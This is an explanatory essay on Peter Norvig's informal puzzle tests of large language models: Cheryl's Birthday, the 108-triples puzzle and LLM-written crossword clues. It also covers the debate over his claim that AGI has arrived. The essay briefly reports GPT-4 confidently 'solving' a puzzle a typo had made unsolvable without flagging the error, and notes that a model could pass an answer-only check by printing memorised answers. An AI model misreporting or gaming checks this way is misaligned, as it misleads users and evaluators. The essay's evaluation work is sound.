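# Peter Norvig's hands-on tests of large language models

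## Peter Norvig, his notebooks and his view of current AI

Peter Norvig is an American computer scientist who wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Stuart Russell. According to Norvig's home page, more than 1,500 universities use the book. He headed the Computational Sciences Division at NASA's Ames Research Center, then moved to Google, where he led the core search algorithms group and served as Director of Research. He is now a Distinguished Education Fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

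Since 2022 Norvig has also been trying out AI models on small puzzles and programming exercises and publishing the results. The tests are informal and few. They are of interest partly because the person running them argued in print in October 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks, had already arrived.

### What he tests, and how

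Most of the models in these tests are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can answer questions and write code. A user supplies a prompt, the text that sets the task, and the model extends it piece by piece. A language model is a probability distribution, P(next word | the words so far). The idea goes back to Claude Shannon in the 1940s, and in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig shows why nobody could fill in such a distribution by hand. If each word depends only on the two before it and the vocabulary has 100,000 words, the model needs 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, probabilities, and the only feasible source for them is data. Instead of a table of these probabilities, an LLM uses billions of numbers that are adjusted during training, and it takes account of far more than two preceding words.

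A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps matter for puzzles, where the first plausible answer is often wrong.

Norvig publishes his tests in *pytudes*, a public collection of short Python programs that he began as practice pieces and named after the musical étude. Most items are notebooks, web documents that combine explanation, runnable code and the code's output. Most of the collection is unrelated to LLMs and covers subjects such as Sudoku, Scrabble, bicycling statistics and overtime rules in American football. His tests of models grew out of this hobby and use the same approach. Norvig picks a small puzzle whose answer a short program can check, gives it to a few public chatbots and prints their full replies alongside his own program.

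A reader can therefore see the exact step where a reply went wrong and try the same prompt on a newer model. But Norvig picked only a handful of puzzles, to his own taste, so they cannot give a reliable success rate for anything.

Contamination is also a problem. If a test question or its answer was in a model's training text, the model may give a correct answer from memory. The risk is high for Norvig's material. His collection lists two notebooks on Cheryl's Birthday, a well-known logic puzzle, dated 2015 and 2020, so his own worked solution had been on the web for years when he gave the puzzle to LLMs in 2024. A correct answer to such a puzzle is weak evidence of reasoning, and a wrong one is more informative because the model failed despite this advantage.

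Norvig makes the case for looking at single successes and failures in his essay on the linguist Noam Chomsky. At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky had complained that statistical models of language merely approximate unanalysed data. Norvig took one of his points to be that such models are incomprehensible and so give no insight. Norvig agreed that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading their values, but replied that one can study its properties, including "where it succeeds and fails" and how its learning depends on the amount of data. Giving a chatbot a puzzle and reading its reply closely is a very small-scale version of such study. He also held that engineering success is "evidence (but not proof)" that a model has got something scientifically right.

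### One Letter Off

Norvig's first notebook on a chatbot-style LLM, *One Letter Off* (Norvig, 2023), shows what happens when the answer can't be checked. It dates from August 2023 and uses a word game invented by the computer scientist Serge Belongie. The player picks a word, drops its last letter to make a second word, and writes a crossword-style clue to the resulting pair. For example, "board" gives "boar board", with the clue "pig plank". In Norvig's variant, the player may drop any letter.

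He used an ordinary program to find good pairs. It represented words as vectors, lists of 300 numbers that place words of similar usage near one another, and ranked each pair by the distance ‖v₁ − v₂‖ between its two vectors. Pairs like "race" and "races" ranked near the bottom because the words mean nearly the same thing, while more surprising pairs ranked higher. Dropping last letters gave 1,129 pairs from a dictionary of 18,331 words. For the clues, he asked PaLM, a Google LLM, to write "a clever crossword puzzle clue" for each phrase.

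Some of the clues were good. For "aspiring aspirin" the model wrote "Wannabe pain reliever", and for "stocky stock" it wrote "Beefy broth". The clues were mostly short and used wordplay. Some broke the basic rule against using an answer word in the clue. For "board boar" the model offered a pig on "the board of directors". The explanations were often worse than the clues. For "pleat plea" the model described a pun on two meanings of "pleat", but one of them, a request or appeal, is a meaning of "plea".

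Norvig did not run the prompting code in the notebook because the replies changed every time, some runs were poor, he could not show his access key, and he did not want to suggest that this was the only LLM to use. He included a selection of replies, mostly good clues, and edited it for brevity. The notebook therefore doesn't give a failure rate, and whether a clue is clever is a matter of taste. The later tests use puzzles with definite answers, so judging them doesn't depend on taste, but they still don't give a failure rate.

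### The claim that AGI is already here

Norvig's view of current AI is best known from an essay he published two months later in the magazine *Noema* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they wrote that the most important parts of AGI already existed in the LLMs of the day: ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude.

In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Norvig come closest to a one-line definition of AGI when they write that these models "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that can be posed and answered in natural language, and on which performance can be measured. Older systems were narrow by comparison. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess, and the 1970s program MYCIN only dealt with bacterial infections.

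Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find that the models are general in five ways. They cover any topic that people have written about online. They perform many tasks, from summarising to customer service. They work in several modalities, mainly text and images, with audio, video and robot sensors in some systems. They handle dozens of languages, and can translate between pairs for which the training data held no example translations. Finally, users can instruct them, with a few worked examples in the prompt or only a description, to attempt tasks that their designers never had in mind. Their argument depends mostly on this last ability, called in-context learning, because it extends a model's range from what was in the training text to whatever a user can describe. One of their examples, which could have come from *pytudes*, is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposite words with equal numbers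 of letters.

They concede that the models invent scholarly citations and court cases, repeat biases from their training data and make simple arithmetic mistakes. They also concede that the models pass law and medical examinations without being fit to practise, because training often aims narrowly at the kinds of question on the test, and that readers tend to mistake fluent prose for intelligence. They argue that none of this counts against generality, and that a machine without any such flaws would be a superintelligence.

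They use the example of ENIAC, a computer from 1945, to argue that generality is separate from quality. ENIAC could carry out instructions in sequence, in loops and on conditions, which earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer could not. It was slow and unreliable, but it was still the first true general-purpose electronic computer. They expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

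The comparison with ENIAC is helpful up to a point. A machine with those few kinds of instruction and enough memory can compute whatever any other computer can, which gives an exact criterion for a general-purpose computer. There is no known equivalent for intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call general intelligence "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine has simply crossed a threshold. They do insist on a real break between systems trained for a fixed set of tasks and systems that take on new ones. But they leave open how well a system must do at the new tasks, and the ENIAC comparison cannot settle that.

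They cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on all-or-nothing scores, which bears directly on puzzle tests. As a simplified example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95 to 0.99, the success rate goes from 11% to 60% to 90%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. Scoring a logic puzzle with one right answer hides gradual improvement in the same way, so Norvig has good reason to print whole replies and not just a tick or a cross.

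### Marcus's objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), calling the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus had earlier worked out criteria for AGI, including reliability, in consultation with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term. The LLMs of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. According to Marcus, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, agreed that the standard for AGI had dropped.

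Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a partial answer, since they had admitted the arithmetic errors and argued that "general" means breadth. That part of the dispute is about a definition. But their 2023 sentence about competence was too strong for the models of that year. Multiplication is an information task that meets all three of their conditions, since humans can do it, it can be posed in words and its results are easy to measure, yet the models were not competent at it. Only the phrase "pretty much" allows for such exceptions, and Marcus lists more, including summarising, writing factual prose and reading a full-length book with understanding. Later models have improved on much of his list, as he predicted the next generation would.

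Marcus also denied that anyone could know which parts of AGI matter most before building the whole. He argued that planning and maintaining a detailed model of the world might turn out to be essential, and that LLMs were weak at both. The *Noema* essay offers less of an answer to this objection. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that neural networks can in theory approximate any function a computer can compute, and that symbolic representations emerge in them during training. These points count against Marcus's view, defended elsewhere, that AI needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols, but they don't show that any particular model of 2023 could plan.

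Marcus was also unimpressed that a program trained to predict words turned out to be useful for other things. He compared it to graphics chips, which were developed for video games and later used to train neural networks, but which nobody calls AGI. I think the essay has the stronger argument here, because a chip needs a programmer to write new software for each use, whereas a user can give an LLM a new task in a sentence. But the argument again depends on competence, since this difference matters little if the model does the task badly.

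Marcus agrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about benchmarks more than their tone suggests. Marcus remarked that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law examinations had gone into training GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distrusted examination scores and asked for novel questions that a model could not answer from memory. They divided criticisms into prescriptive ones, which require an intelligent system to be built a certain way, and empirical ones, which a system can rebut by passing "a well-constructed test". This is a fair standard, but failing such a test must then count against a claim of competence.

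### What Norvig said in 2025

Norvig returned to the subject in Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*, a podcast interview published on 17 November 2025. He stood by the essay but did not much like the term AGI, which he said has no clear definition. He does not expect a moment when people will agree that AGI has arrived, because they get used to each improvement as it comes. He said that if a 2025 chatbot had suddenly appeared in 1990, everybody would have called it AGI.

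Norvig told Digital Disruption that he and Agüera y Arcas had been referring to a shift in AI around 2022, from programs for specific jobs to programs that do things their inventors never thought of. He repeated the ENIAC comparison and said that the machines remained flawed "in many, many, many ways". He would rather work on making them more reliable and safer than argue about AGI. He said they still needed better reasoning in some respects and a better connection to the physical world. He expects to achieve this by improving the present approach, whereas the AI researcher Yann LeCun, with whom he otherwise largely agrees, would abandon it and start again.

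One of Norvig's comments does not fit easily with the essay. He said the first chatbots produced one word after another without pausing to think, which seemed to him less like artificial intelligence than like an "artificial politician". Models that try several approaches, criticise and compare them, and only then respond seemed to him "much more like intelligence". The politician remark was a joke, but the chatbots of 2023 were largely of the kind it described. The two statements are consistent only if "general" in 2023 meant breadth and implied very little about the quality of the thinking.

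### The order of events

Norvig ran the 2024 and 2025 tests after the essay, so they could not have informed it, but they can still support, qualify or undercut its claims. He had already reviewed code from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system, in 2022 and played One Letter Off with PaLM in the summer of 2023, but the essay mentions neither.

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *AlphaCode Automated Programming* | Review of machine-written programs |
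| August 2023 | *One Letter Off* | LLM-written clues for a word game |
| October 2023 | *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* | The essay with Agüera y Arcas |
| 2024 | *LLMs, Theory of Mind, and Cheryl's Birthday* | A logic puzzle about who knows what |
| 2024 | *The Languages of English, Math, and Programming* | Three numbers that multiply to 108 |
| November 2025 | *AGI Is Here* | The podcast interview |
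| December 2025 | *Advent of Code 2025: AI LLM Edition* | LLM-written solutions to a yearly set of programming puzzles, beside Norvig's own |

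## The Cheryl's Birthday test of nine models, 2024

Cheryl's Birthday is a logic puzzle that went viral in April 2015. Albert and Bernard want to know when Cheryl's birthday is, and she gives them ten possible dates:

- May 15, 16 or 19
- June 17 or 18
- July 14 or 16
- August 14, 15 or 17

She then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day, and both know she has done so. Albert says he doesn't know the birthday but knows that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard says he didn't know at first, but now he does. Albert says he now knows too. The reader has to work out the date.

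In 2024 Norvig gave this puzzle to nine LLMs and published the results in the notebook *LLMs, Theory of Mind, and Cheryl's Birthday*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. In his description of the notebook in the *pytudes* index, Norvig asks whether LLMs have "enough theory of mind" to solve the puzzle. The puzzle suits this question because the list of dates alone doesn't favour any answer, and the solution depends on what the two men know about each other.

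### The solution

Albert's first remark rules out every date in May and June. The days 18 and 19 each occur only once in the list, so Bernard would have known the birthday was June 18 if Cheryl had told him "18", or May 19 if she had told him "19". Albert knows just the month, so he can be certain that Bernard doesn't know the birthday only if that month contains neither of those days. The remark therefore eliminates even dates like May 15, which would have left Bernard guessing. Five dates remain, two in July and three in August.

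Bernard follows this reasoning and says that he now knows. If his day were 14, he still couldn't tell July 14 from August 14, so the birthday must be July 16, August 15 or August 17. Albert then says that he knows too. If his month were August, he would still have two possible dates, so it must be July, and the birthday is July 16.

With July 16 as the true date, these are the dates that each person considers possible at each point:

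| Point in the conversation | Albert (heard "July") | Bernard (heard "16") | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | July 14, July 16 | May 16, July 16 | All ten dates |
| After Albert's first remark | July 14, July 16 | July 16 | July 14, July 16, August 14, August 15, August 17 |
| After Bernard's remark | July 16 | July 16 | July 16, August 15, August 17 |
| After Albert's second remark | July 16 | July 16 | July 16 |

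### The same solution as a program

In *When is Cheryl's Birthday?*, Norvig (2015) solved the puzzle with a short Python program. He argued that this was more direct than using a pencil, because a programmer only has to describe the problem faithfully and let the computer try all ten dates, without discovering the steps of the solution. His program represents a person's knowledge as a list of the dates they still consider possible. The person knows the birthday when only one date remains.

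Write M(d) for the dates in the same month as d, and D(d) for the dates with the same day number, d itself included in both. The three remarks then become three tests of a date d:

1. Albert's first remark is true if M(d) has more than one date and, for every date e in M(d), D(e) has more than one date.
2. Bernard's remark is true if D(d) has more than one date and exactly one of them passes test 1.
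3. Albert's second remark is true if exactly one date in M(d) passes test 2.

Test 1 leaves five dates, test 2 leaves three of those, and test 3 leaves July 16. The easiest part to get wrong is "for every" in test 1. Albert doesn't know which day Bernard heard, so he has to consider each day it might have been. A programmer who leaves this out, and checks only that Bernard doesn't know, removes just May 19 and June 18. The other eight dates use four day numbers twice each, so Bernard could never work out the answer and the program would find no solution.

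In May 2015 Norvig (2015) ran a tidier version of the April code on other lists of dates. Gabe Gaster had extended that code to generate ten new dates, and Norvig's program confirmed that they gave a unique answer, July 30. Norvig then drew 10,000 random lists of ten dates from a pool of 50. About 6% gave a puzzle with one answer, about 7% left two or three possible dates, and 87% had no solution. Changing the dates carelessly will therefore usually break the puzzle, but a computer can generate many valid new versions.

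### What the models did in 2024

Two other people's accounts of the 2024 notebook agree on the outcome. *Care to prove you're more useful than an LLM?*, a post on a forum for the Elixir programming language, says Norvig found that no major LLM could produce a solution that handled other dates. This implies that the models had to produce a general method, since a bare answer can't handle other dates. The post's writer took up the challenge with an Elixir program. Mike James reported in October 2024 that the models could give the standard answer but none could handle variations.

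An example that is not from Norvig's notebook shows why the variation matters. Swapping the 16 in July with the 17 in August gives July 14 and 17 and August 14, 15 and 16. May and June drop out as before, because 18 and 19 still occur only once. Bernard's remark rules out 14, which leaves July 17, August 15 and August 16, and Albert's second remark leaves July 17. A model that has only memorised the original answer, July 16, will fail because that date is no longer on the list, but a program that carries out the three tests will work unchanged.

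### GPT-4 and the altered puzzle

Norvig was not the first to vary the puzzle. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024), in *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, gave it to GPT-4 for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. They ran the original wording three times, clearing the model's memory each time, and got three correct answers with fluent explanations in different styles. They then changed the names and months but kept the days in place:

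- October 15, 16 or 19
- January 17 or 18
- April 14 or 16
- December 14, 15 or 17

The answer is now April 16. A model could have found it by translating the months back into the familiar ones, but GPT-4 reasoned wrongly in all three runs, giving two wrong answers and reaching April 16 once. In two of the runs it mentioned May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. The sample is tiny, but the contrast with the original version is clear. If the wording made no difference and three of the six replies were bound to be sound, the chance that all three would be replies to the original version is only 1 in 20.

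Perez-Cruz and Shin describe the first altered run in detail. GPT-4 removed both January dates and October 19, but mistakenly kept October 15 and 16. Its answer, December 17, follows from that one mistake, because 17 is the only day that occurs once among the seven dates it kept, so Bernard's remark would pick out that date. The run is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 mishandled Albert's knowledge of Bernard. Perez-Cruz and Shin also criticise the model for answering instead of recognising its own ignorance, but the run is poor evidence for this, since they are wrong that no further progress was possible after the mistake.

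The Financial Times' *AI has all the answers. Even the wrong ones* offers better evidence for that weakness. Its columnist tried the puzzle with new names and the months January to April, and both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o reached false conclusions at several steps. In the columnist's first attempt, a typo had made the puzzle unsolvable, but GPT-4 "solved" it without mentioning the error.

The Bank for International Settlements test complements Norvig's. Perez-Cruz and Shin asked for a date and an explanation, and they changed only the puzzle's surface details. Norvig's test, as the forum post describes it, required a method that works on other lists of dates. GPT-4 wrote no program in the Bank's test, so programming errors can't explain its failures there. Those failures make it more plausible that the models in Norvig's test also had trouble with the reasoning itself, but one model's failures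 don't explain what went wrong with all nine of them.

### How people do

People find these puzzles hard too. In *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles* (2025), Minculescu, Top and colleagues gave 49 bachelor's students up to eight puzzles of this type, with pen and paper and a 45-minute limit. Most of the students had never heard of Cheryl's Birthday. Some versions replaced the birthday with a coffee order, a favourite toy or a friend's hairstyle but kept the same logical structure.

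The puzzles differed in their order of theory of mind, the number of changes of perspective a solver needs to make. In a first-order puzzle, Bernard says he knows. In a second-order puzzle, Albert says he doesn't know and Bernard says that now he does, so the solver has to reason about Bernard reasoning about Albert. In a third-order puzzle, Albert says he knows that Bernard doesn't know, and Bernard then works out the answer. The famous puzzle contains this exchange and adds a second remark by Albert.

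The average solving time rose from 131 seconds for first-order puzzles to 194 for second-order puzzles and about 260 for third- and fourth-order puzzles. Mistakes also became more common at higher orders. Of the 42 students who finished all eight puzzles, 21 got at least half of them right and five got none. Minculescu and colleagues put the chance of guessing an answer correctly at one in 12.

These students have theory of mind in everyday life, so failing a Cheryl puzzle can't show that someone lacks it. The puzzle also requires patience and keeping track of several lists at once. A computer program can track the lists easily, but an LLM that works through the puzzle in prose can lose track of one, much as a person does.

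### Does the failure show a lack of theory of mind?

The models in Norvig's test could have failed for at least three reasons. They may have lacked the theory of mind to understand what Albert's first remark implies. They may have relied on their memory of the famous version. Or they may have understood the conversation but written faulty code.

Norvig changed the dates, which is a good way to tell a memorized answer from a general solution. This was worth doing because GPT-4's failures had already shown how convincing a memorized solution can look.

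Norvig's test is much less able to separate a missing theory of mind from bad programming. He may connect the two because of his argument for solving the puzzle with a program. If writing the program only means describing faithfully what each speaker knows, a wrong program suggests a wrong understanding of the speakers. The missing "for every" is a clear example, because without it the code confuses "Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know" with "Bernard doesn't know".

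But some faults have nothing to do with theory of mind, including one in Norvig's own program of April 2015. Its main function accepts a new list of dates, but the function that works out what Albert and Bernard know still uses the original ten. Given Gaster's dates, the program returns nothing, although the answer is July 30. On the list with 16 and 17 swapped, it returns July 17, which is correct only by luck. A user could avoid the fault by editing the list at the top and running everything again, and Norvig's May version replaces the stored list each time. An LLM that reproduced his April program from memory would fail on other dates in the same way.

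A control task would help to tell the explanations apart. The first test can be stated without mentioning people, as keeping only the months in which every day number also occurs in another month. The other two tests have similar plain versions. If a model can program these conditions but fails when they come as a conversation, it has trouble working out what the speakers know. If it fails at both, it has trouble with nested conditions whether or not they describe minds. Asking the model what Bernard would know if his day were 19, and what Albert can therefore rule out, would also show which step it misunderstands.

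Norvig's result is strong evidence that the models of 2024 lacked a reliable general solution to this puzzle, but only weak evidence about theory of mind. Whatever its cause, the failure counts against the claim of broad competence in his essay with Agüera y Arcas.

### Other tests of theory of mind, and newer models

Research on theory of mind in LLMs has met the same difficulties on a larger scale. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to tasks that an earlier study had presented as a success for LLMs. The changes kept the principle of each task, but the results reversed. As with Cheryl's Birthday, success on the familiar wording did not reliably predict success on a close variant.

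By contrast, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that LLMs matched adults on tasks in which one mental state is about another, as when Albert knows what Bernard doesn't know. This seems hard to reconcile with Norvig's result from the same year, but people's reasoning also varies between tasks. Minculescu and colleagues cite experiments in which people managed fourth-order reasoning about stories but tended to go no further than second-order reasoning in strategic games. In another experiment, most children aged eight to ten who passed a second-order test about false beliefs could not apply the same kind of reasoning in a game. An LLM may likewise answer questions about a story correctly but be unable to turn a conversation into a working procedure.

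Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built SimpleToM to test separately whether a model can tell what someone knows and whether it can use that information. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model may be able to say that Mary doesn't know about the mould but fail to use this fact to predict what she will do or to judge whether her behaviour is reasonable. Norvig's test is closer to the prediction and judgement questions, since a model has to use what it understands about Albert and Bernard to write a procedure.

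By February 2025, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, the evidence on whether these models have a theory of mind was still mixed, and more evaluations had not brought agreement. One more puzzle was unlikely to decide the question, however carefully Norvig ran it.

Reasoning models ought to do better at a puzzle that consists of successive eliminations. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested such models in July 2025 and found that their performance also declined as tasks became harder. It also used altered versions of well-known puzzles. In one of the originals, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the solver must determine whether all of them can end up the same colour.

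The chameleons can't all become the same colour. For that to happen, the other two colours must both fall to zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3, so some pair would have to start with a difference divisible by 3, but the differences here are 2, 2 and 4. If there were 16 yellow chameleons instead (a change made only for illustration), the answer would be yes. One meeting between yellow and maroon would leave 15 purple, 15 yellow and 16 maroon, and 15 meetings between purple and yellow would then turn them all maroon. A model that recognises the puzzle and repeats the usual "no" would get this version wrong.

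These results are from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so they do not show how a model of late 2026 would do on Cheryl's Birthday. Perez-Cruz and Shin expected their own altered version to stop being a useful test once it was online, because later models would be trained on the correct analysis. A new trial should therefore use new dates, which Norvig's 2015 program can generate and check.

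## Three numbers that multiply to 108: answering directly or writing a program, 2024

Norvig's other LLM puzzle of 2024 is to list every set of three different positive integers whose product is 108. He asked nine models for the list itself and, in a separate prompt, for a program to produce it.

In Norvig's notebook *The Languages of English, Math, and Programming*, two of the nine models succeeded when asked for a list of answers, and seven succeeded when asked for a program. Norvig wrote in the index of *pytudes* that LLMs "do better at producing a program to solve this puzzle" than at solving it directly.

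### Finding the eight triples

Call the numbers a, b and c, from smallest to largest. Since a × a × a must be less than 108, a can't be more than 4. That leaves four cases:

- If a is 1, then b × c is 108, which gives 1-2-54, 1-3-36, 1-4-27, 1-6-18 and 1-9-12.
- If a is 2, then b × c is 54, which gives 2-3-18 and 2-6-9.
- If a is 3, then b × c is 36, which gives 3-4-9.
- If a is 4, then b × c is 27, which is impossible because b and c would be at least 5 and 6.

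There are eight triples. A typical error in the models' lists was to leave out 1 as a factor, which omitted five of them.

The total of 8 can be confirmed without listing all the sets. Since 108 = 2² × 3³, there are 6 ways to share the two 2s among three positions and 10 ways to share the three 3s, which gives 60 ordered triples. Twelve of them repeat a number (1-1-108, 2-2-27, 3-3-12 and 3-6-6, each in three orders). The other 48 include each set of three different numbers in six orders, so there are 48 ÷ 6 = 8 sets.

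A short Python program finds the triples by brute force:

```python
from itertools import combinations

n = 108
divisors = [d for d in range(1, n + 1) if n % d == 0]
print([(a, b, c) for a, b, c in combinations(divisors, 3) if a * b * c == n])
```

The fourth line collects the 12 divisors of 108. The last line checks all 220 ways of choosing three of them and keeps those whose product is 108. The programmer doesn't need to notice that a is at most 4, or even to think of divisors, because a computer can try all 204,156 sets of three different numbers up to 108 in well under a second.

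Programs can also give wrong answers. One that allows repeated numbers prints 12 triples, and one that counts different orders separately prints 48. But a program needs only one correct rule, while a model answering directly can make a mistake on each triple. If it finds each triple with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it lists all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). This may explain some of the gap between the two prompts.

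### How much nine models can show

The rise from two successes to seven looks large, but the sample is very small. The usual exact test for paired results ignores any model that did equally well with both prompts. If the choice of prompt made no difference, each remaining model would be equally likely to do better with either one. In the most favourable case for Norvig, five models did better with the program prompt and none did worse. The chance that all five would do better with the same prompt is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If six did better and one did worse, the figure rises to 0.125.

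A one-sided test halves these figures, but it is appropriate only if the tester predicted the direction in advance. Replies also vary from run to run, as Norvig had found with PaLM the year before, so relying on a single reply to each prompt could easily misclassify one or two models. No statistical test on these results can show whether the pattern holds for other puzzles. Larger experiments that researchers had already run in 2022 provide better evidence for that.

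### Language or computation?

Norvig concluded that the language a problem-solver uses matters. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a similar point in 1911, when he wrote that good notation relieves the brain of unnecessary work and "sets it free to concentrate on more advanced problems". Brown University's course slides *Notation I* pair his remark with algebra from when mathematicians wrote in prose. The reader has to halve the number of the roots, which gives 5, and multiply this by itself, a step that a modern reader would write as (10/2)².

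Whitehead was thinking of people who still do the work themselves, only with less effort. With a program, a computer does the work. Readers of Norvig's result have accordingly suggested two other explanations for it:

- Training text may contain more worked examples of such problems in code than in English, so the models had more to imitate.
- A program hands the computation to a machine, while a model that answers directly has only a limited amount of computation for each word.

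The limit exists because an LLM does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. If it starts its reply with the finished list, it has little opportunity to test candidates, but writing out the working gives it more. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, an August 2023 blog post, the prompt taught the model to break sums into tiny steps without running any code, so that 86 + 7 became 80 + 13 and then 93. The method is hard to classify, though, because strict rules for rewriting equations are also a kind of notation.

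Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, compared the two things directly. Their method, program-aided language modelling, shows a model a few problems worked in Python and asks it to write a program for a new one. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, then computes the answer. They tested Codex, an LLM for writing code, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words:

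| How Codex answered | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% |
| Steps in English, then the answer | 65.6% |
| Python, with Codex working out the result itself | 23.2% |
| Python, with an interpreter working out the result | 72.0% |

Running the Python code instead of only writing it improved results by almost 49 percentage points. Writing the code without running it was barely better than answering directly, and much worse than reasoning in English.

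That last comparison is a little unfair to Python. The English steps state each intermediate result, such as 5 + 6 = 11, while the Python examples give only formulas, such as the money left being the initial money minus the money spent. Without an interpreter, Codex had to do all the arithmetic at the end. So the 23.2% may reflect the limit on computation per word more than any weakness of Python as a language for reasoning.

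On these problems, reasoning in English scored within seven percentage points of writing Python for an interpreter to run. The gap widened when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 23.1% of the questions by reasoning in English and 61.2% by writing programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, Codex wrote nearly the same English reasoning for the easy and hard versions, so its main problem was arithmetic.

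The arithmetic in Norvig's puzzle is easy, and the hard part is not missing anything. Two other tests in *PAL* are closer to this puzzle. In one, which involved counting objects of a given type in a list, using programs raised the success rate from 73.0% to 96.7%. In the other, which asked questions about a row of coloured objects, accuracy with English steps fell as the row got longer, while accuracy with programs stayed close to 100%.

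These results favour the computation explanation, but whether they count against Norvig's conclusion depends on what he meant. If he meant that models reason better in code even when nothing runs it, *PAL* offers no support. But he may have meant that a programming language helps because a machine can run what is written in it, an argument he made in 2015 about Cheryl's Birthday. In that case, the computation explanation shows why the language matters.

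### Familiarity with code

*PAL* also gives some support to the training-text explanation. Gao and colleagues removed the comments from their Python examples and replaced the meaningful variable names with random characters. Neither change affects how a program runs, yet on two of the tasks accuracy fell below that of English steps. Codex was trained on code in which names mostly mean something, and it wrote worse programs without them. A model also has to know a programming language well to gain anything by using it. An older model that was weak at code, text-davinci-001, did better with English steps than with programs, while its stronger successors did better with programs.

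A more recent comparison, HackerNoon's *comparing llms coding abilities across programming languages*, supports the same conclusion. Five models each solved more of 321 database problems in MySQL than in Oracle SQL, a related language, by about 10 to 19 percentage points. The article relates such gaps to the languages' popularity. A computer runs the code in both cases, so the computation explanation can't account for the difference, though Oracle SQL may be harder to write correctly.

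It is less clear that the models lacked English examples of Norvig's puzzle. A question in the 2022 AMC 8, an American school mathematics contest, asks how many ways three different positive integers can have the product 100. Random Math's *problem 3* works through the possible values of the smallest number in plain English and finds four ways, one of which is 1-2-50. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2022 AMC 8 Problem 3* adds the shortcut that the cube of the smallest number must be below 100. Either method works for 108, and both solutions start with 1, the factor that models tended to forget. Two web pages aren't enough to show how much of each kind of text the models had seen, but a model that had learned this method could have answered in English.

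### Why a program didn't help with Cheryl's Birthday

Writing programs helps a lot with the 108 puzzle, but no model in Norvig's other test produced a general solution to Cheryl's Birthday, which is harder to describe. In the 108 puzzle, the numbers must be different and have the right product, and both conditions translate into code almost word for word. For Cheryl's Birthday, a model has to work out what Albert's remark implies about every day that Bernard might have heard. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, once an interpreter does the evaluation, the model's only remaining task is to turn the problem into steps that can run. If the model misunderstands the problem at that stage, the interpreter can't correct the mistake, and running the program accurately will still produce a wrong answer.

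Writing a program is therefore not always better than answering directly. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) describes a system that decides for each problem which the model should do. This fits Norvig's conclusion well, since the system chooses the language to suit the problem.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would change one thing at a time and use many target numbers, most of them unlikely to appear in any worked example. The number 1,080, for instance, has 48 triples. The program above finds them once the user changes the value of n, but a direct answer becomes six times as long. Three comparisons would be enough to start with:

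| Condition | Compared with | A clear gap would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Full working in English | Python that the model traces by hand, writing down every value | The language itself |
| Python that the model traces by hand | The same Python, run by a computer | Handing over the computation |
| Ordinary Python, run by a computer | Python with invented words for its keywords, also run by a computer | Familiarity from training text |

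When comparing English with hand-traced Python, the working should be about equally long in both, so that the model gets a similar amount of computation. Familiarity could still affect the result, because a model may have seen more of one kind of working than the other. The invented keywords help to estimate this effect because they make Python's vocabulary unfamiliar without changing its structure. If the computation explanation is right, the advantage of running the code should also grow with the number of triples.

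Asking an LLM to trace a program by hand is a realistic test, because at least one method relies on it. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Chain of Code, in which an interpreter runs whatever code it can and the LLM imitates an interpreter for the rest.

The experimenter should read the programs as well as their output. A model that remembers the eight triples could write a program that just prints them and pass a test that checks only the answer. Changing 108 to another number would expose such a program. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) criticises earlier research for scoring final answers and overlooking the programs behind them.

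### What has changed since 2024

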